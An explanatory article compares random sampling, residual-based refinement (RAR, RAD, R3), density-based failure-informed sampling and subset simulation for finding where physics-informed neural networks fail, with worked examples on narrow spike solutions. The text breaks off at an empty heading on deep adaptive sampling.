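# Finding where a trained model fails: adversarial search compared with random, residual-based and density-based sampling

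## The problem: a model that is accurate on average and wrong in a small region

A trained model can have a small average error over its whole range of inputs and still be badly wrong in a small part of that range. Its developers then want to find that part and retrain the model on examples from it. The four common ways to find it are random sampling, residual-based refinement, density-based sampling and adversarial search. Researchers have compared these methods most directly on neural networks that solve differential equations, where they can calculate how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation at any input, even without knowing the solution.

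### A missed peak

The Poisson equation, −Δu = f, describes things like the steady temperature u of a plate with a heat source f. (Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u in each direction.) Gao, Yan and Zhou (2022), in *Failure-Informed Adaptive Sampling for PINNs*, picked a source for which the exact solution, on the square where x and y run from −1 to 1, is

u(x, y) = exp(−1000[(x − 0.5)² + (y − 0.5)²])

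This is a spike of height 1 at (0.5, 0.5). It drops to half its height within 0.026 of the centre and is practically zero over the rest of the square.

They first trained a small network on 2,000 uniformly spread points, then continued training it in three separate runs, each adding points chosen by a different method. The run that added more uniform points ended with a relative L2 error of 0.736. This error is the square root of the ratio of total squared error to total squared solution, so a network that returned zero everywhere would score 1. At 0.736, the network had missed most of the spike. The run using residual-based refinement ended with an error of 0.215, and the run using a density-based method ended with 0.090.

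The model misses the spike because the spike is so narrow. The disc where it stands above half its height covers about 0.05% of the square, so only about one of 2,000 random points falls inside it. A wider peak and more points don't necessarily help much. Song (2025), in *RL-PINNs*, tested a peak with twice the area, started with 5,000 points, added another 1,000 uniform points, and still got a relative error of 0.42. Residual-based refinement reduced the error only to 0.29.

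Missing the spike barely changes the average error over the square. The network that returns zero everywhere has a mean squared error of 0.0004, although it is off by 1 at the centre of the spike. *Annealed adaptive importance sampling method in PINNs* (2024) reports a milder case on a one-peak problem, where the sampling methods had similar L2 errors but different maximum errors after short training runs.

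### How the network learns an equation

The network in this example is a physics-informed neural network (PINN), which learns to satisfy a differential equation at chosen points. It takes the coordinates (x, y) and returns a number u_θ(x, y), where θ stands for the network's weights. Automatic differentiation, the same software that computes gradients in ordinary deep learning, gives the exact derivatives of that output with respect to x and y. Putting these into the equation gives the residual:

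r(x, y; θ) = −Δu_θ(x, y) − f(x, y)

The residual is zero wherever the network satisfies the equation. The points at which training enforces the equation are the collocation points. The loss is the average squared residual over N of them, plus a similar term for the values on the boundary:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ r(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)² + boundary term

An optimiser then adjusts θ to reduce L. The residual is a convenient error signal because no step requires the true solution.

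### Failure region and failure probability

A model's failure region depends on how much error counts as failure. Gao and colleagues use the size of the residual, |r|, as the error function and fix a threshold ε_r. The failure region is the set of inputs where |r| exceeds ε_r, and the failure probability is the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution lands in that region. Under the uniform distribution, this probability is the region's share of the input domain's volume. The same definitions apply to any other error function, such as a classifier's loss or the gap between a fast approximation and a full simulation.

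The spike experiment used a threshold of 0.1 and stopped adding points once the estimated failure probability fell below a tolerance ε_p, also 0.1. This worked. Training stopped after four rounds, and the failure probability had fallen along with the solution error. But the network that returns zero everywhere would pass the same test immediately, because its residual exceeds 0.1 on only about 1% of the square, even though it is 4,000 at the centre of the spike. The test misses this error because the failure probability measures only how much of the input space has a residual above the threshold, not how large the residual is.

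The same weakness shows up in the error bound that Gao and colleagues prove for linear equations with a stability property:

‖u − u_θ‖ ≤ (√2 / C₁) · √( S(M²ε_p + ε_r²) + ε_b² )

Here S is the area of the domain, M is the largest residual anywhere, ε_b is the error on the boundary and C₁ is a constant of the equation. The proof splits the domain into the failure region, which has area at most Sε_p and a squared residual of at most M², and the rest, where the squared residual is below ε_r². The bound therefore contains the term M²ε_p. When M is 4,000 and ε_p is 0.1, this term is 1.6 million, which makes the bound useless. The bound becomes useful only when M has fallen, and checking that requires finding the largest residual.

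### Low loss, wrong solution

There are two distinct reasons why a low training loss doesn't guarantee a good solution.

One reason a model can be accurate on average and wrong in a small region is that the training loss averages over the collocation points and leaves out everything between them. *DAS-PINNs* (2021) gives a ten-dimensional example in which the solution is a bump at the origin, exp(−10‖x‖²), on the cube [−1, 1]¹⁰. With 200,000 uniform points, the training loss went close to zero while the relative error near the origin was of order one. A random point in that cube has an average squared distance of 10/3 from the origin, and at that distance the bump's height is around 10⁻¹⁵. A network that returns zero therefore satisfies the equation at nearly every point in its training set.

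Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, plotted the residual between the collocation points. On a wave equation with a 12 × 12 grid of these points, the residual dipped at the grid points and rose between them. In their failed runs, the training loss fell while the loss on a separate, much denser set of points stayed high. They regard this as ordinary overfitting. When they added a penalty on the slope of the residual, the network solved the wave equation on the same 144 points, which challenges the idea that these failures call for better sampling. Still, smoothing the residual can't reveal a spike that no point comes near. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) attributes residual spikes in narrow regions to poor coverage by collocation points, and recommends adding points there.

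The other reason is that the residual is only a stand-in for the solution error, and the two can be large in different places. One example is the convection equation, which describes an initial pattern moving at constant speed. When the speed is high, PINNs tend to return zero over most of the domain. Zero satisfies the equation exactly, so the residual vanishes across the whole area where the answer is wrong and is large only in the narrow zone where the output passes from correct values to zero. Adding points in that zone may well fix the problem, since the error starts there, but a map of the residual would badly understate how much of the solution is wrong.

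Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, found that the worse of two networks can have the lower residual. He trained 64 matched pairs on two systems of equations. In each pair, one network had a defining identity of the system built in (for instance, that a flux equals the gradient of u), and the other was only penalized for breaking it. In 53 of the 64 pairs, the network that broke the identity had the lower residual. The penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and the residual in this comparison covered the main equation but not the identity, so the result is mostly evidence against judging a network by one residual alone. *Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation* (2026) gives a clearer example, a PINN whose residual was nearly zero but whose temperature field was far from the exact one.

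### The loop and the four ways to search

All four methods fit into the same loop:

1. Train the model on the current set of points.
2. Look for inputs where the error is large.
3. Add them to the training set.
4. Retrain, and return to step 2 until the model passes some test or the budget runs out.

*RAMS* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes most adaptive sampling for PINNs in nearly these terms. The methods differ mainly in step 2, though there are other variations (one version of *DAS-PINNs* replaces the whole training set in each round).

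- Random sampling, also known as Monte Carlo sampling, draws inputs independently from a fixed distribution. It ignores where the model is wrong, so a failure region gets points in proportion to its probability.
- Residual-based refinement draws a pool of random candidates, computes the residual at each one, and keeps or favours the worst. It cannot keep a point that the pool doesn't contain.
- Density-based sampling fits a probability distribution to the high-residual region and draws new points from it. Gao and colleagues fit a Gaussian, while *DAS-PINNs* trains a second neural network to represent more complicated shapes.
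- Adversarial search treats the input itself as the thing to optimise, and moves it uphill on the error, usually by following the gradient. Where it ends up depends on where it starts and on the slopes around that start.

Random sampling is a stronger competitor than the spike suggests. In *PINNeval*, von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer (2026) redrew 8,192 random points throughout training, with a modern optimiser and careful balancing of the loss terms, and compared this with four adaptive methods. Random redrawing was the most accurate on two of the four equations they highlight. On the other two, it was slightly less accurate than LAS, a noisy form of adversarial search that moves points towards larger residuals and adds a random nudge at each step.

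Adversarial search is useful because it doesn't have to land in the failure region by luck. *PINNs failure region localization and refinement through white-box adversarial attack* (2026) calls the search independent of the size of the failure region, which seems too strong. The search still has to start at a point where the slope of the error leads to the region, and around an isolated spike the error can be so flat that there is no useful slope to follow.

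### What the searcher can see

"White-box" in that title means the searcher has access to the model's internals and can compute how the error changes as the input changes. With black-box access, the searcher sees only outputs. Random sampling needs no gradients or weights, and the residual-based and density-based methods need only the error at each point they try. Gradient-based adversarial search needs white-box access, or has to estimate the gradient from many extra queries.

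Access to the model and access to its error are separate. Someone who trains a PINN has both, because they have the network and the equation. An engineer who trains a surrogate model, a fast learned substitute for a slow simulation, has all the weights but must run the simulation to learn the true error at a new input. Someone who tests a language model through a commercial interface may be able to judge each answer easily but have no access to gradients.

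### Finding, covering and estimating

These searches can have three different aims, and it is easy to credit a method with achieving one when it has only achieved another. The easiest is to find a single failure. A harder aim is to find all the failure regions, which matters for retraining because a region that nobody finds gets no new training points. The third is to estimate how often failures occur when inputs come from a stated distribution.

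Suppose the solution has two spikes, one at (0.5, 0.5) and another at (−0.5, −0.5), a variant that Gao and colleagues also test. A search that returns 1,000 high-residual points, all at the first spike, has found a failure but hasn't covered all the failure regions. Those points also don't give the failure probability, because the search selected them for their high residuals. Estimating that probability requires independent draws from the stated distribution, or draws from another known distribution with each point weighted to correct for the difference. Similarly, provoking one failure in a test of an AI agent doesn't show how often users will encounter it.

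The adversarial approach comes from image classification, where researchers found that they could make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. One such image is enough to prove the weakness. Adaptive mesh methods in numerical analysis aim for coverage. They estimate the error in every cell of a grid and refine the cells where it is large, so that the error ends up roughly even. *DAS-PINNs* points out that the spike problem is an old test for these methods.

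The terms "failure region" and "failure probability" come from reliability engineering. *Simulation free reliability analysis* (2020) describes the field's primary aim as estimating the probability that a system fails. Engineers have long used search to make this estimate. In one standard approach, they run an optimisation to find the most probable point of failure, approximate the border of the failure region around that point, and calculate the probability from the approximation. *An efficient surrogate-aided importance sampling framework for reliability analysis* (2020) notes that the result can be far off when there are several such points. An engineer who finds only one will leave the other regions out of the calculation and underestimate the probability of failure.

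## Random sampling and residual-based refinement

Independent random draws avoid that mistake because they can land in regions that nobody suspected. However, they need many draws to reach a region whose probability is small.

### How many random draws it takes

Suppose the failure region has probability p. One random draw misses it with probability 1 − p, so N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, that number has to be 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms gives

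N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. A region with a probability of 0.01 takes about 300 draws, and one with a probability of 0.001 takes about 3,000. The spike from the previous section stands above half its height on about 0.05% of the square, so it takes about 5,500. With 2,000 random points, there is about one chance in three that all of them miss that disc.

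The rule also works in reverse. If N random draws turn up no failures, then p is below 3/N, at the same 95% confidence. For example, if a model has no failures on 10,000 random inputs, its failure probability is probably below about 0.0003, but it may still have a failure region.

Estimating p takes many more draws than finding one failure. If p is estimated as the fraction of N draws that land in the failure region, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/N), and dividing by p gives a relative error of about 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of failures in the sample. After 3/p draws, the sample contains three failures on average and the relative error is 58%. Reducing the error to 10% takes a hundred failures, or 100/p draws. At that accuracy, checking the tolerance of 0.1 that Gao and colleagues set for the failure probability takes about 1,000 draws, and a tolerance of 0.001 would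 take 100,000.

None of these formulas depend on the input's dimension. A model that fails whenever its first coordinate is above 0.9, on a range from −1 to 1, has a failure probability of 5% whether it takes two inputs or two hundred, and about 60 draws will probably find a failure. Dimension matters when the failure region is small in every direction.

Take a model that is wrong inside a ball of radius 0.1 and right everywhere else, with inputs uniform on the cube [−1, 1]^d:

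| Dimension d | Ball's share of the cube, p | Draws for a 95% chance of one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0079 | 380 |
| 3 | 0.00052 | 5,700 |
| 5 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 million |
| 10 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹³ |

The ball fits inside a small cube of side 0.2, a tenth of the side of the large cube, so each extra dimension divides the small cube's share of the large cube's volume by ten. The ball also fills less of the small cube as the dimension grows, from 79% in two dimensions to only 0.25% in ten. At a million residual evaluations per second, the two-dimensional search would take less than a millisecond and the ten-dimensional one about 139 days.

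Replacing the points repeatedly during training allows more draws without using more points at a time. Visser, Heinlein and Giovanardi (2026) included random redrawing in their comparisons in *PACMANN*. On two of their problems, they drew a new set of 2,500 points every 50 steps for 35,000 steps, or about 1.75 million draws in total. A fixed set of 2,500 points has a 2.5% chance of hitting a region with a probability of 10⁻⁵, while the redrawn sets would hit it about 17 times. But each point that lands in the region is used for only 50 training steps.

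### Spreading the points more evenly

Random points clump in some places and leave gaps in others. Latin hypercube sampling and the Halton sequence are common ways to spread points more evenly.

To place N points, Latin hypercube sampling divides the range of each coordinate into N equal slices and puts exactly one point in every slice of every coordinate. In two dimensions, each row and each column of an N × N grid contains one point. The positions are otherwise random, and *How to Avoid Trivial Solutions in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2021) describes the method as a compromise between random sampling and a grid.

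The Halton sequence involves no randomness. The first coordinate of point i comes from writing i in base 2, reversing the digits and placing them after "0." to form a base-2 fraction. This gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on, so new points fall into the gaps between earlier ones. The second coordinate uses base 3 in the same way (1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9), the third uses base 5, and each further coordinate uses the next prime.

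Both methods estimate averages more accurately, which matters because the training loss is an average. *A comprehensive study of non-adaptive and residual-based adaptive sampling* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) found that Halton points and similar sequences generally work better than both random and Latin hypercube points when the points stay fixed during training. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) attributes the gain to a better estimate of the average squared residual. It also notes that the coordinates of Halton points can become correlated.

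Latin hypercube sampling is also good at finding a failure region that is narrow in only one coordinate. Suppose the model fails in a band that covers 1% of the range of x and the full range of every other coordinate. With 200 Latin hypercube points, the band always contains at least one complete slice and therefore at least one point, whereas 200 independent draws have a 13% chance of missing it.

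For a region that is small in every coordinate, the gain is slight. Taken on its own, each point of a Latin hypercube is still uniform over the cube, so the expected number of hits among N points is still Np. The chance of at least one hit can't be larger than the expected number of hits, and a 95% chance therefore takes at least 0.95/p points. Independent draws take 3/p. So even ideal spacing would reduce the cost by a factor of only about three. (Much the same argument works for Halton points and grids if the region is equally likely to be anywhere.)

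In high dimensions, a grid that is certain to hit the region can need more points than random sampling needs for a 95% chance of hitting it. In two dimensions, a 15 × 15 grid has a point inside every disc of radius 0.1, so 225 points are enough for certainty, while random sampling needs 380 for a 95% chance. In ten dimensions, the grid cells' diagonals are much longer relative to their sides, so the same guarantee takes 32 points along each axis. The full grid then has 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵, points, roughly a hundred times as many as random sampling needs.

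### RAR: keep the worst candidates

Residual-based refinement trains on only some of the random candidates it draws. This saves a lot of computation, because each candidate needs only one residual evaluation, while training may evaluate the residual at a collocation point thousands of times.

The oldest version of residual-based sampling for physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) is residual-based adaptive refinement (RAR). *An Imbalanced Learning-based Sampling Method for Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025) traces it to 2019 work by Lu and colleagues, who took the idea from adaptive mesh refinement. In each round, RAR draws M candidate points, adds the m with the largest residuals to the training set, and keeps all the old points.

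Keeping m of M candidates can make the selected points at most M/m times as dense in any region as random points would be. Song kept 200 candidates from each pool of 1,000, so the limit was a factor of five. Five rounds on the single-peak problem produced 5,000 candidates. The disc where the peak is above half its height covers 0.11% of the square, so about five candidates fell inside it. At most about five of the 1,000 points RAR added to the training set could therefore have been inside the disc, however large the residuals there were.

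RAR can also put all of its new points in one place. Suppose two regions each cover 1% of the domain, with a residual of 10 in one and 5 in the other, and RAR keeps 20 candidates from a pool of 2,000. About 20 candidates land in each region, and nearly all of those RAR keeps come from the region where the residual is 10. The other region gets few new points until training has brought the larger residual below 5. *Provably Accurate Adaptive Sampling for Collocation Points in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Caradot, Emonet and colleagues, 2025) describes this loss of exploration as RAR's main limitation, apart from its need for a dense set of candidates.

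### RAD: redraw everything from a density

Wu and colleagues proposed residual-based adaptive distribution (RAD), which replaces RAR's hard cut-off with a probability. At each update, RAD discards the whole training set and draws a new one of the same size from the density

p(x) ∝ r(x)^k / E[r^k] + c

Here r(x) is the absolute residual at x, and E[r^k] is the average of r^k over the domain. The exponent k controls how strongly the points concentrate where the residual is large, and the constant c keeps some points everywhere else. Because r^k/E[r^k] has an average of 1, a fraction 1/(1 + c) of the new points follow the residual and c/(1 + c) are drawn uniformly. With the default, k = c = 1, half the points are drawn uniformly.

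In practice, RAD also starts from a random pool. It computes the formula at every candidate, rescales the results to add up to 1, and uses them as the probabilities for choosing candidates.

Suppose the residual r is 10 in a region that covers 1% of the volume, and 1 everywhere else. With k = 1, the average residual is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.09. A point drawn in proportion to the residual lands in the region with probability 0.1/1.09, or 9.2%, compared with 1% for a uniform point. With c = 1, half the points are of each kind, so the overall probability is 5.1%. With k = 2, the average of r² is 1.99, and a point drawn in proportion to r² lands in the region with probability 1/1.99, or about 50%.

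| k | c | Share of new points in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 0 | 50.3% |

So the default RAD settings give this region about five times as many points as random sampling would, even though its residual is ten times as large as elsewhere. With c = 1, the region's share can't go above about 50% however large the residual becomes, because half the points are always drawn uniformly. Concentrating points more heavily can make training less stable, and Jeong, Seo and Hwang (2025) show that methods which favour high residuals need smaller learning rates to stay stable.

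Redrawing the points also changes the objective the network minimises. The loss is still a plain average over the training set, but the set now contains five times as many points from the difficult region, so errors there count five times as much. Suitably weighting the squared residuals on a uniform set of points would have the same effect on average. Von Bargen and colleagues therefore put adaptive sampling and pointwise weighting in the same category, and cite a proof that RAD and one of the weighting methods have the same objective. The two approaches can still differ when the difficult region is tiny, because a uniform set may have no points there to weight.

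### RAR-D: add points from the same density

RAR-D, also from Wu and colleagues, draws m new points from RAD's density each round and, like RAR, adds them to the existing training set. Its default settings are k = 2 and c = 0, which would put about half of the new points in the region from the example. Setting c to zero is less risky than in RAD because the original points stay in the training set and continue to cover the rest of the domain.

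Different papers use these names for different procedures. *OpenPINN/PINO* (2026) follows Wu and colleagues in defining RAD as a method with a fixed number of points. Song's "RAD" adds 200 to 1,000 points per round and never removes any, so by that definition it is RAR-D with RAD's default k and c. Its results therefore aren't directly comparable with those from papers that redraw the whole set. *Fixed-budget online adaptive learning for physics-informed neural networks. Towards parameterized problem inference* (2022) points out that the timing of the updates also matters for both methods.

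### R3: hold on to what random sampling finds

Random redrawing makes a very large number of draws over a training run, but at each update it discards the high-residual points it has found. *Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling* (Daw, Bu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to keep them. At each update, R3 computes the average residual over the current training points, retains the points above this average, and replaces the rest with new uniform draws. R3 releases a retained point once training has reduced its residual to below the average.

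In the example with a residual of 10 on 1% of the volume, about 10 of 1,000 random points fall in the region. The first update keeps those 10 and redraws the other 990, which adds about 10 more. If training made no progress on the region, half the points would be inside it after about 70 updates. In a real run, the residual there would normally fall well before that, and R3 would release the points for use elsewhere. Caradot and colleagues note that R3 comes with a proof that it accumulates points where a high residual persists and releases them once training has resolved it.

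R3 doesn't need a separate pool. It uses the residuals that training already computes at the training points, and it explores by drawing replacement points uniformly. Each update therefore draws fewer new points than a large pool would provide, but updates can be much more frequent.

### A region that no candidate hits

RAR, RAD and RAR-D choose from a pool of random candidates, so the 3/p rule applies to the size of the pool. A pool of 2,000 contains about two candidates from a region with a probability of 0.001, and about 13% of such pools contain none. If RAR keeps 200 candidates from a pool with two in the region, the other 198 come from outside it. RAD can give those two candidates very high probabilities, but it can only draw the same two points from the region, repeatedly if it samples with replacement and once each if it doesn't.

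When no candidate lands in the failure region, the method's output does not show that the region was missed. RAR still returns the points with the largest residuals in its pool. If the residual is 1 at every candidate, RAD's density is flat and it samples uniformly, as it would for a model with no failure region. R3 has the same limitation, because it can retain only points that have already been drawn at random.

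RAR often does a little better than this, because residuals tend to rise gradually around a failure. For the spike in the previous section, a network that returns zero has a residual above 0.1 on about 1% of the square, about twenty times the area of the disc where the spike is above half its height. A pool of 2,000 would contain around 20 candidates from that wider area. RAR would probably add them to its training set, which would then have more points near the spike.

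RAR draws each new pool uniformly over the whole square, so finding high residuals near (0.5, 0.5) does not make it more likely to draw its next candidates there. Some methods do use earlier residuals to decide where to sample. *Efficient Global-Local Fusion Sampling for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) makes new points by adding random noise to each existing training point, with less noise where the residual is larger, so the new points lie closest to the training points with high residuals.

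### What a large pool costs

Drawing a bigger pool is the simplest response to these problems, but recent papers generally describe it as requiring too much computation. Song calls evaluating so many candidates "prohibitively expensive" for high-dimensional or high-order equations. Visser and colleagues say that RAR and RAD are computationally demanding in high dimensions because they must evaluate the residual at sufficiently many points. *Efficient Global-Local Fusion Sampling* describes a residual-based density over the whole domain as effective but computationally demanding. Wu and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that high-dimensional problems would need other methods.

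Evaluating candidates took much less time than these descriptions suggest. On Song's ten-dimensional problem, RAR evaluated five pools of 5,000 candidates in 0.82 seconds, compared with about 2,830 seconds of training. On a fourth-order equation in two dimensions, five pools of 1,000 took 0.52 seconds out of about an hour. Song also says that repeated retraining makes these methods three to five times slower, but the paper's total times are nearly equal because every method trained for the same number of steps. On the single-peak problem, RAR took 614 seconds and Song's own method took 592.

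Visser and colleagues found a larger but still modest slowdown. On a Poisson equation in five dimensions, random redrawing took 751 seconds, RAR took 773 and RAD took 841. RAD was only 12% slower than random redrawing, even though it updated its points about 700 times. RAR and RAR-D were far less accurate than random redrawing on that problem, which is a bigger concern than the extra time.

These timings are for pools of the size people use, which in high dimensions are much too small to find a compact region. The solution to Song's ten-dimensional problem is the same bump as in the *DAS-PINNs* example, and it is above half its height inside a ball of radius 0.26. The ball fills about 4 × 10⁻⁹ of the cube, so a 95% chance of one hit takes about 750 million candidates. At the speed of Song's runs, about 30,000 candidates per second, evaluating them would take almost seven hours. A GPU would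 probably process larger batches more efficiently, but the evaluation would have to be repeated at every update. So the claim that large pools take too much computation seems right for pools large enough to find the bump, but not for the ones used in these experiments.

### Placing points by the residual's second derivatives

None of these methods comes with a reason why the density of points should be proportional to r, r², or anything else. Caradot and colleagues treated the choice of points as a numerical integration problem. The training loss approximates the integral of the squared residual over the domain, so they asked which points make that approximation most accurate.

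In one dimension, the trapezoid rule approximates an integral by joining neighbouring points on the curve with straight lines and adding up the areas underneath. Its error on an interval of width h is h³/12 times the second derivative f″ at some point in the interval. The rule is exact where the curve is straight and poor where it bends sharply, whatever the height of the curve. With N equal trapezoids on [a, b], the total error is at most

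(b − a)³ / (12N²) · max|f″|

Caradot and colleagues divide [a, b] into k equal intervals and find M_j, the largest |f″| in interval j. They give each interval a number of trapezoids proportional to √M_j. This makes the error bound roughly the same in every interval, much as adaptive mesh methods are meant to do across cells. They prove that the bound on the total error is never worse than the bound for equal spacing, and that it improves as f″ varies more.

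If |f″| reaches 100 in one interval and 1 in another, the rule assigns 20 of 22 trapezoids to the first interval and 2 to the second. This reduces the worst-case error by about 40% compared with using 11 in each. The gain can be larger on real functions, such as sin(1/√x) between 0.1 and 1, which bends mostly near the left end. For this function, 25 equal trapezoids gave an error of 16.4%, and the refined placement gave 1.89%.

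For a PINN, the method keeps RAD's procedure but replaces the residual in the density with the second derivatives of the squared residual, which form a matrix called the Hessian in several dimensions. The method did well on the three test problems, although on one it learned more slowly than ordinary residual-based sampling. That problem's solution has a long flat stretch in the middle, where the second derivative was small but the residual wasn't. The method placed few points there, so the network's errors on that stretch had little effect on the training loss.

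The theory is narrower than the phrase "provably accurate" in the title might suggest. The proof covers only one dimension, because in two dimensions the natural replacement for a straight line is a surface with an xy term, which breaks the argument. The guarantee also concerns how accurately the points measure the loss, not how accurately the trained network solves the equation.

The theorem also assumes that the largest second derivative in each interval is known. In the one-dimensional examples, Caradot and colleagues estimated it from 100 evenly spaced points per interval. For their two-dimensional PINN, they computed the density at 40,000 random candidates and drew 400 training points from them. By the 3/p rule, a pool of this size should include points in regions with probabilities as low as about 0.00008, but it still misses any spike that falls between the candidates. The Hessian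 also grows from three distinct entries in two dimensions to 55 in ten, and Caradot and colleagues acknowledge that it can require a lot of computation. They suggest computing only a random selection of the entries at each update.

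## Density-based sampling

Density-based sampling fits a distribution to the worst points found so far and draws candidates from that distribution, so the candidates move towards the failure region. RAR instead draws a new uniform pool every round, regardless of what it found in the previous one.

### Failure-informed PINNs

Gao and colleagues took their version, failure-informed PINNs, from reliability engineering. It starts from a limit-state function,

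g(x) = |r(x)| − ε_r

which is positive inside the failure region and negative outside it. They stop training once the estimated failure probability is below the tolerance ε_p, and until then they add points from the failure region after each round. They describe RAR as a relative of this scheme that looks for failures with plain uniform draws.

Their own way of looking is self-adaptive importance sampling. With their default settings, it works like this:

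1. Draw 300 points, uniformly the first time, and sort them by residual.
2. If fewer than 30 are in the failure region, fit a Gaussian to the 30 worst, cut it off at the edges of the domain, draw 300 new points from it and sort again. Repeat until at least 30 are in the failure region.
3. Fit a final Gaussian to the 30 worst points and draw 1,000 points from it.
4. Add the points that land in the failure region to the training set.

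The Gaussian's new mean and covariance are just those of the 30 worst points:

μ_new = (1/30) Σ xᵢ

Σ_new = (1/29) Σ (xᵢ − μ_new)(xᵢ − μ_new)ᵀ

The 1,000 final points also give the estimate of the failure probability, once each is weighted to correct for coming from the Gaussian.

With a network that returns zero everywhere and a threshold of 0.1, the failure region around the earlier spike at (0.5, 0.5) covers about 1% of the square, so about three of the first 300 points are in it. The residual falls off with distance from the spike, so the 30 worst points are roughly the 30 nearest, all within about 0.36 of the centre. A Gaussian fitted to them has a standard deviation of about 0.18 in each direction, and 19% of its draws land in the failure region, which is enough to move on to step 3. The final Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and about 980 of its 1,000 draws are in the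 failure region. The whole search takes 1,600 residual evaluations, and 1,600 uniform draws would have produced about 16 points in that region.

This calculation assumes that the residual increases toward the spike even where it is tiny. A real network also has small errors all over the square. If those errors determined the ranking of points outside the failure region, the 30 worst points would be three near the spike and 27 scattered at random. The fitted Gaussian would then have a standard deviation of 0.57 in each direction, almost the same as the uniform distribution's 0.58, and the next 300 points would contain about four failures instead of three.

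### Finding a centre that no sample hit

A Gaussian can be centred somewhere that no sample has reached, which is very useful in high dimensions. Gao and colleagues tested the bump exp(−10‖x‖²) in nine dimensions. It exceeds half its height on only 4 × 10⁻⁸ of the cube, so 300 uniform points will almost certainly miss that part. But the residual extends much further. With this test's threshold of 0.01, a network that returns zero fails on a ball of radius 1, which fills 0.64% of the cube.

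The 30 worst of 300 uniform points surround the origin at a distance of more than 1, for the most part. Their average is close to the origin, and about a quarter of the draws from the fitted Gaussian land in the failure region. In the experiment, the solution error fell steadily over eight updates, while the runs with uniform sampling and RAR made no visible progress. (The stopping rule was much less impressive here. The tolerance was 0.5%, so a network that returned zero would only just have failed the test.)

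The sampler can also move outside the area where the network was trained. On an unbounded problem with a peak at (4, 4), the initial training points were all between −2 and 2 in both coordinates. After four updates, the new points had gathered around the peak and the relative error had fallen to 0.023. The search had a slope to follow, because the failure region of a network that returns zero would begin about 2.8 from the origin, well within reach of the first draws.

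Choosing better training points doesn't fix every training problem. On the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how a mixture separates into phases, failure-informed sampling only reduced the relative error from 0.68 to 0.50. With uniform points, weighting the loss so that the network learned earlier times first reduced the error to 0.024. Combining this weighting with failure-informed sampling reduced it to 0.0065. So the order of training was the main obstacle, and sampling helped once the network learned the times in order.

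### One Gaussian, two failure regions

The mean of the worst points is near the centre of the failure region when there is only one, but falls between the regions when there are two. Suppose inputs range from −1 to 1, and the model fails equally badly in two regions, each 0.02 wide, at −0.8 and 0.8. If 15 of the 30 worst points are near each region, the fitted mean is 0, where the model is right, and the standard deviation is about 0.8.

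The new Gaussian is densest at 0. About 1.5% of its draws land in the two failure regions, compared with 2% of uniform draws, so the fit has made the search worse than random sampling. Fitting again gives nearly the same Gaussian.

If, by chance, 25 of the worst points are near 0.8 and only five are near −0.8, the next Gaussian is about ten times as dense at 0.8 as at −0.8, and the one after that will probably miss the left region altogether. The search can still find the left region later, because it starts again from uniform draws after each round of training, and the left region is the worst that remains once the network has learned the right one. But the estimate of the failure probability leaves out the left region, so training may stop before the search gets to it.

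A mixture of several Gaussians is the obvious fix. Gao and colleagues fit one with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between assigning points to components and refitting each component. On the problem with two spikes, their plots show errors of up to roughly 0.4 with uniform sampling, 0.04 with RAR and 0.02 with the mixture, a fairly small gain over RAR. *Failure-Informed Adaptive Sampling for PINNs, Part III* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses a truncated mixture for inverse problems, such as working out the conductivity inside an object from electrical measurements.

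A Gaussian mixture needs more data than a single Gaussian, and someone has to choose the number of components. In nine dimensions, each component has 9 numbers in its mean and 45 in its covariance, so thirty points are few even for one component, let alone three.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation avoids fitting a shape. Au and Beck proposed it in 2001 for estimating small failure probabilities, according to *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Stochastic Gradients* (2021). In *Failure-Informed Adaptive Sampling for PINNs, Part II* (2023), Gao, Tang and colleagues used it to replace the single Gaussian.

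Sampling can reach a rare region through a series of easier thresholds. Suppose each level has 1,000 points, with the first 1,000 drawn uniformly. The residual that only the worst 100 exceed becomes the first threshold. Each of those 100 points then starts a Markov chain, which proposes random moves and rejects any that would take the residual below the threshold. Nine new points from each chain bring the total back to 1,000, all with residuals above the first threshold. The worst 100 of these set the second threshold, and the process repeats until more than a tenth of the points exceed the threshold that defines failure.

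Each level keeps a tenth of the previous one, so the failure probability is about

P_F ≈ 0.1^m · q

where m is the number of intermediate thresholds and q is the fraction of the last set of points that are in the failure region. With m = 4 and q = 0.3, the estimate is 3 × 10⁻⁵. Getting there takes 4,600 points, while random sampling would need about 100,000 for a 95% chance of a single hit. The saving is real, although points from the same chain resemble each other, so the estimate is less precise than it would be with the same number of independent points.

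In the example with regions at −0.8 and 0.8, some chains would start near each region, and nothing would average them into a point at 0. The search can still lose a region if, at some level, none of its points are among the worst tenth. If the residual is flat up to the edge of the failure region, the choice of the "worst" tenth is arbitrary and the thresholds don't guide the search toward the region.

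In Part II, Gao and colleagues also kept the training set at a constant size by swapping points in and out. On problems with two and four spikes, using 500 to 2,000 points, their method's error was up to ten times lower than that of a standard PINN or residual-based refinement on the same schedule. On the ten-dimensional bump, their method's error kept falling as they raised the number of training points from 5,000 to 20,000, while the errors of the other two methods stayed flat.

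### Deep adaptive sampling

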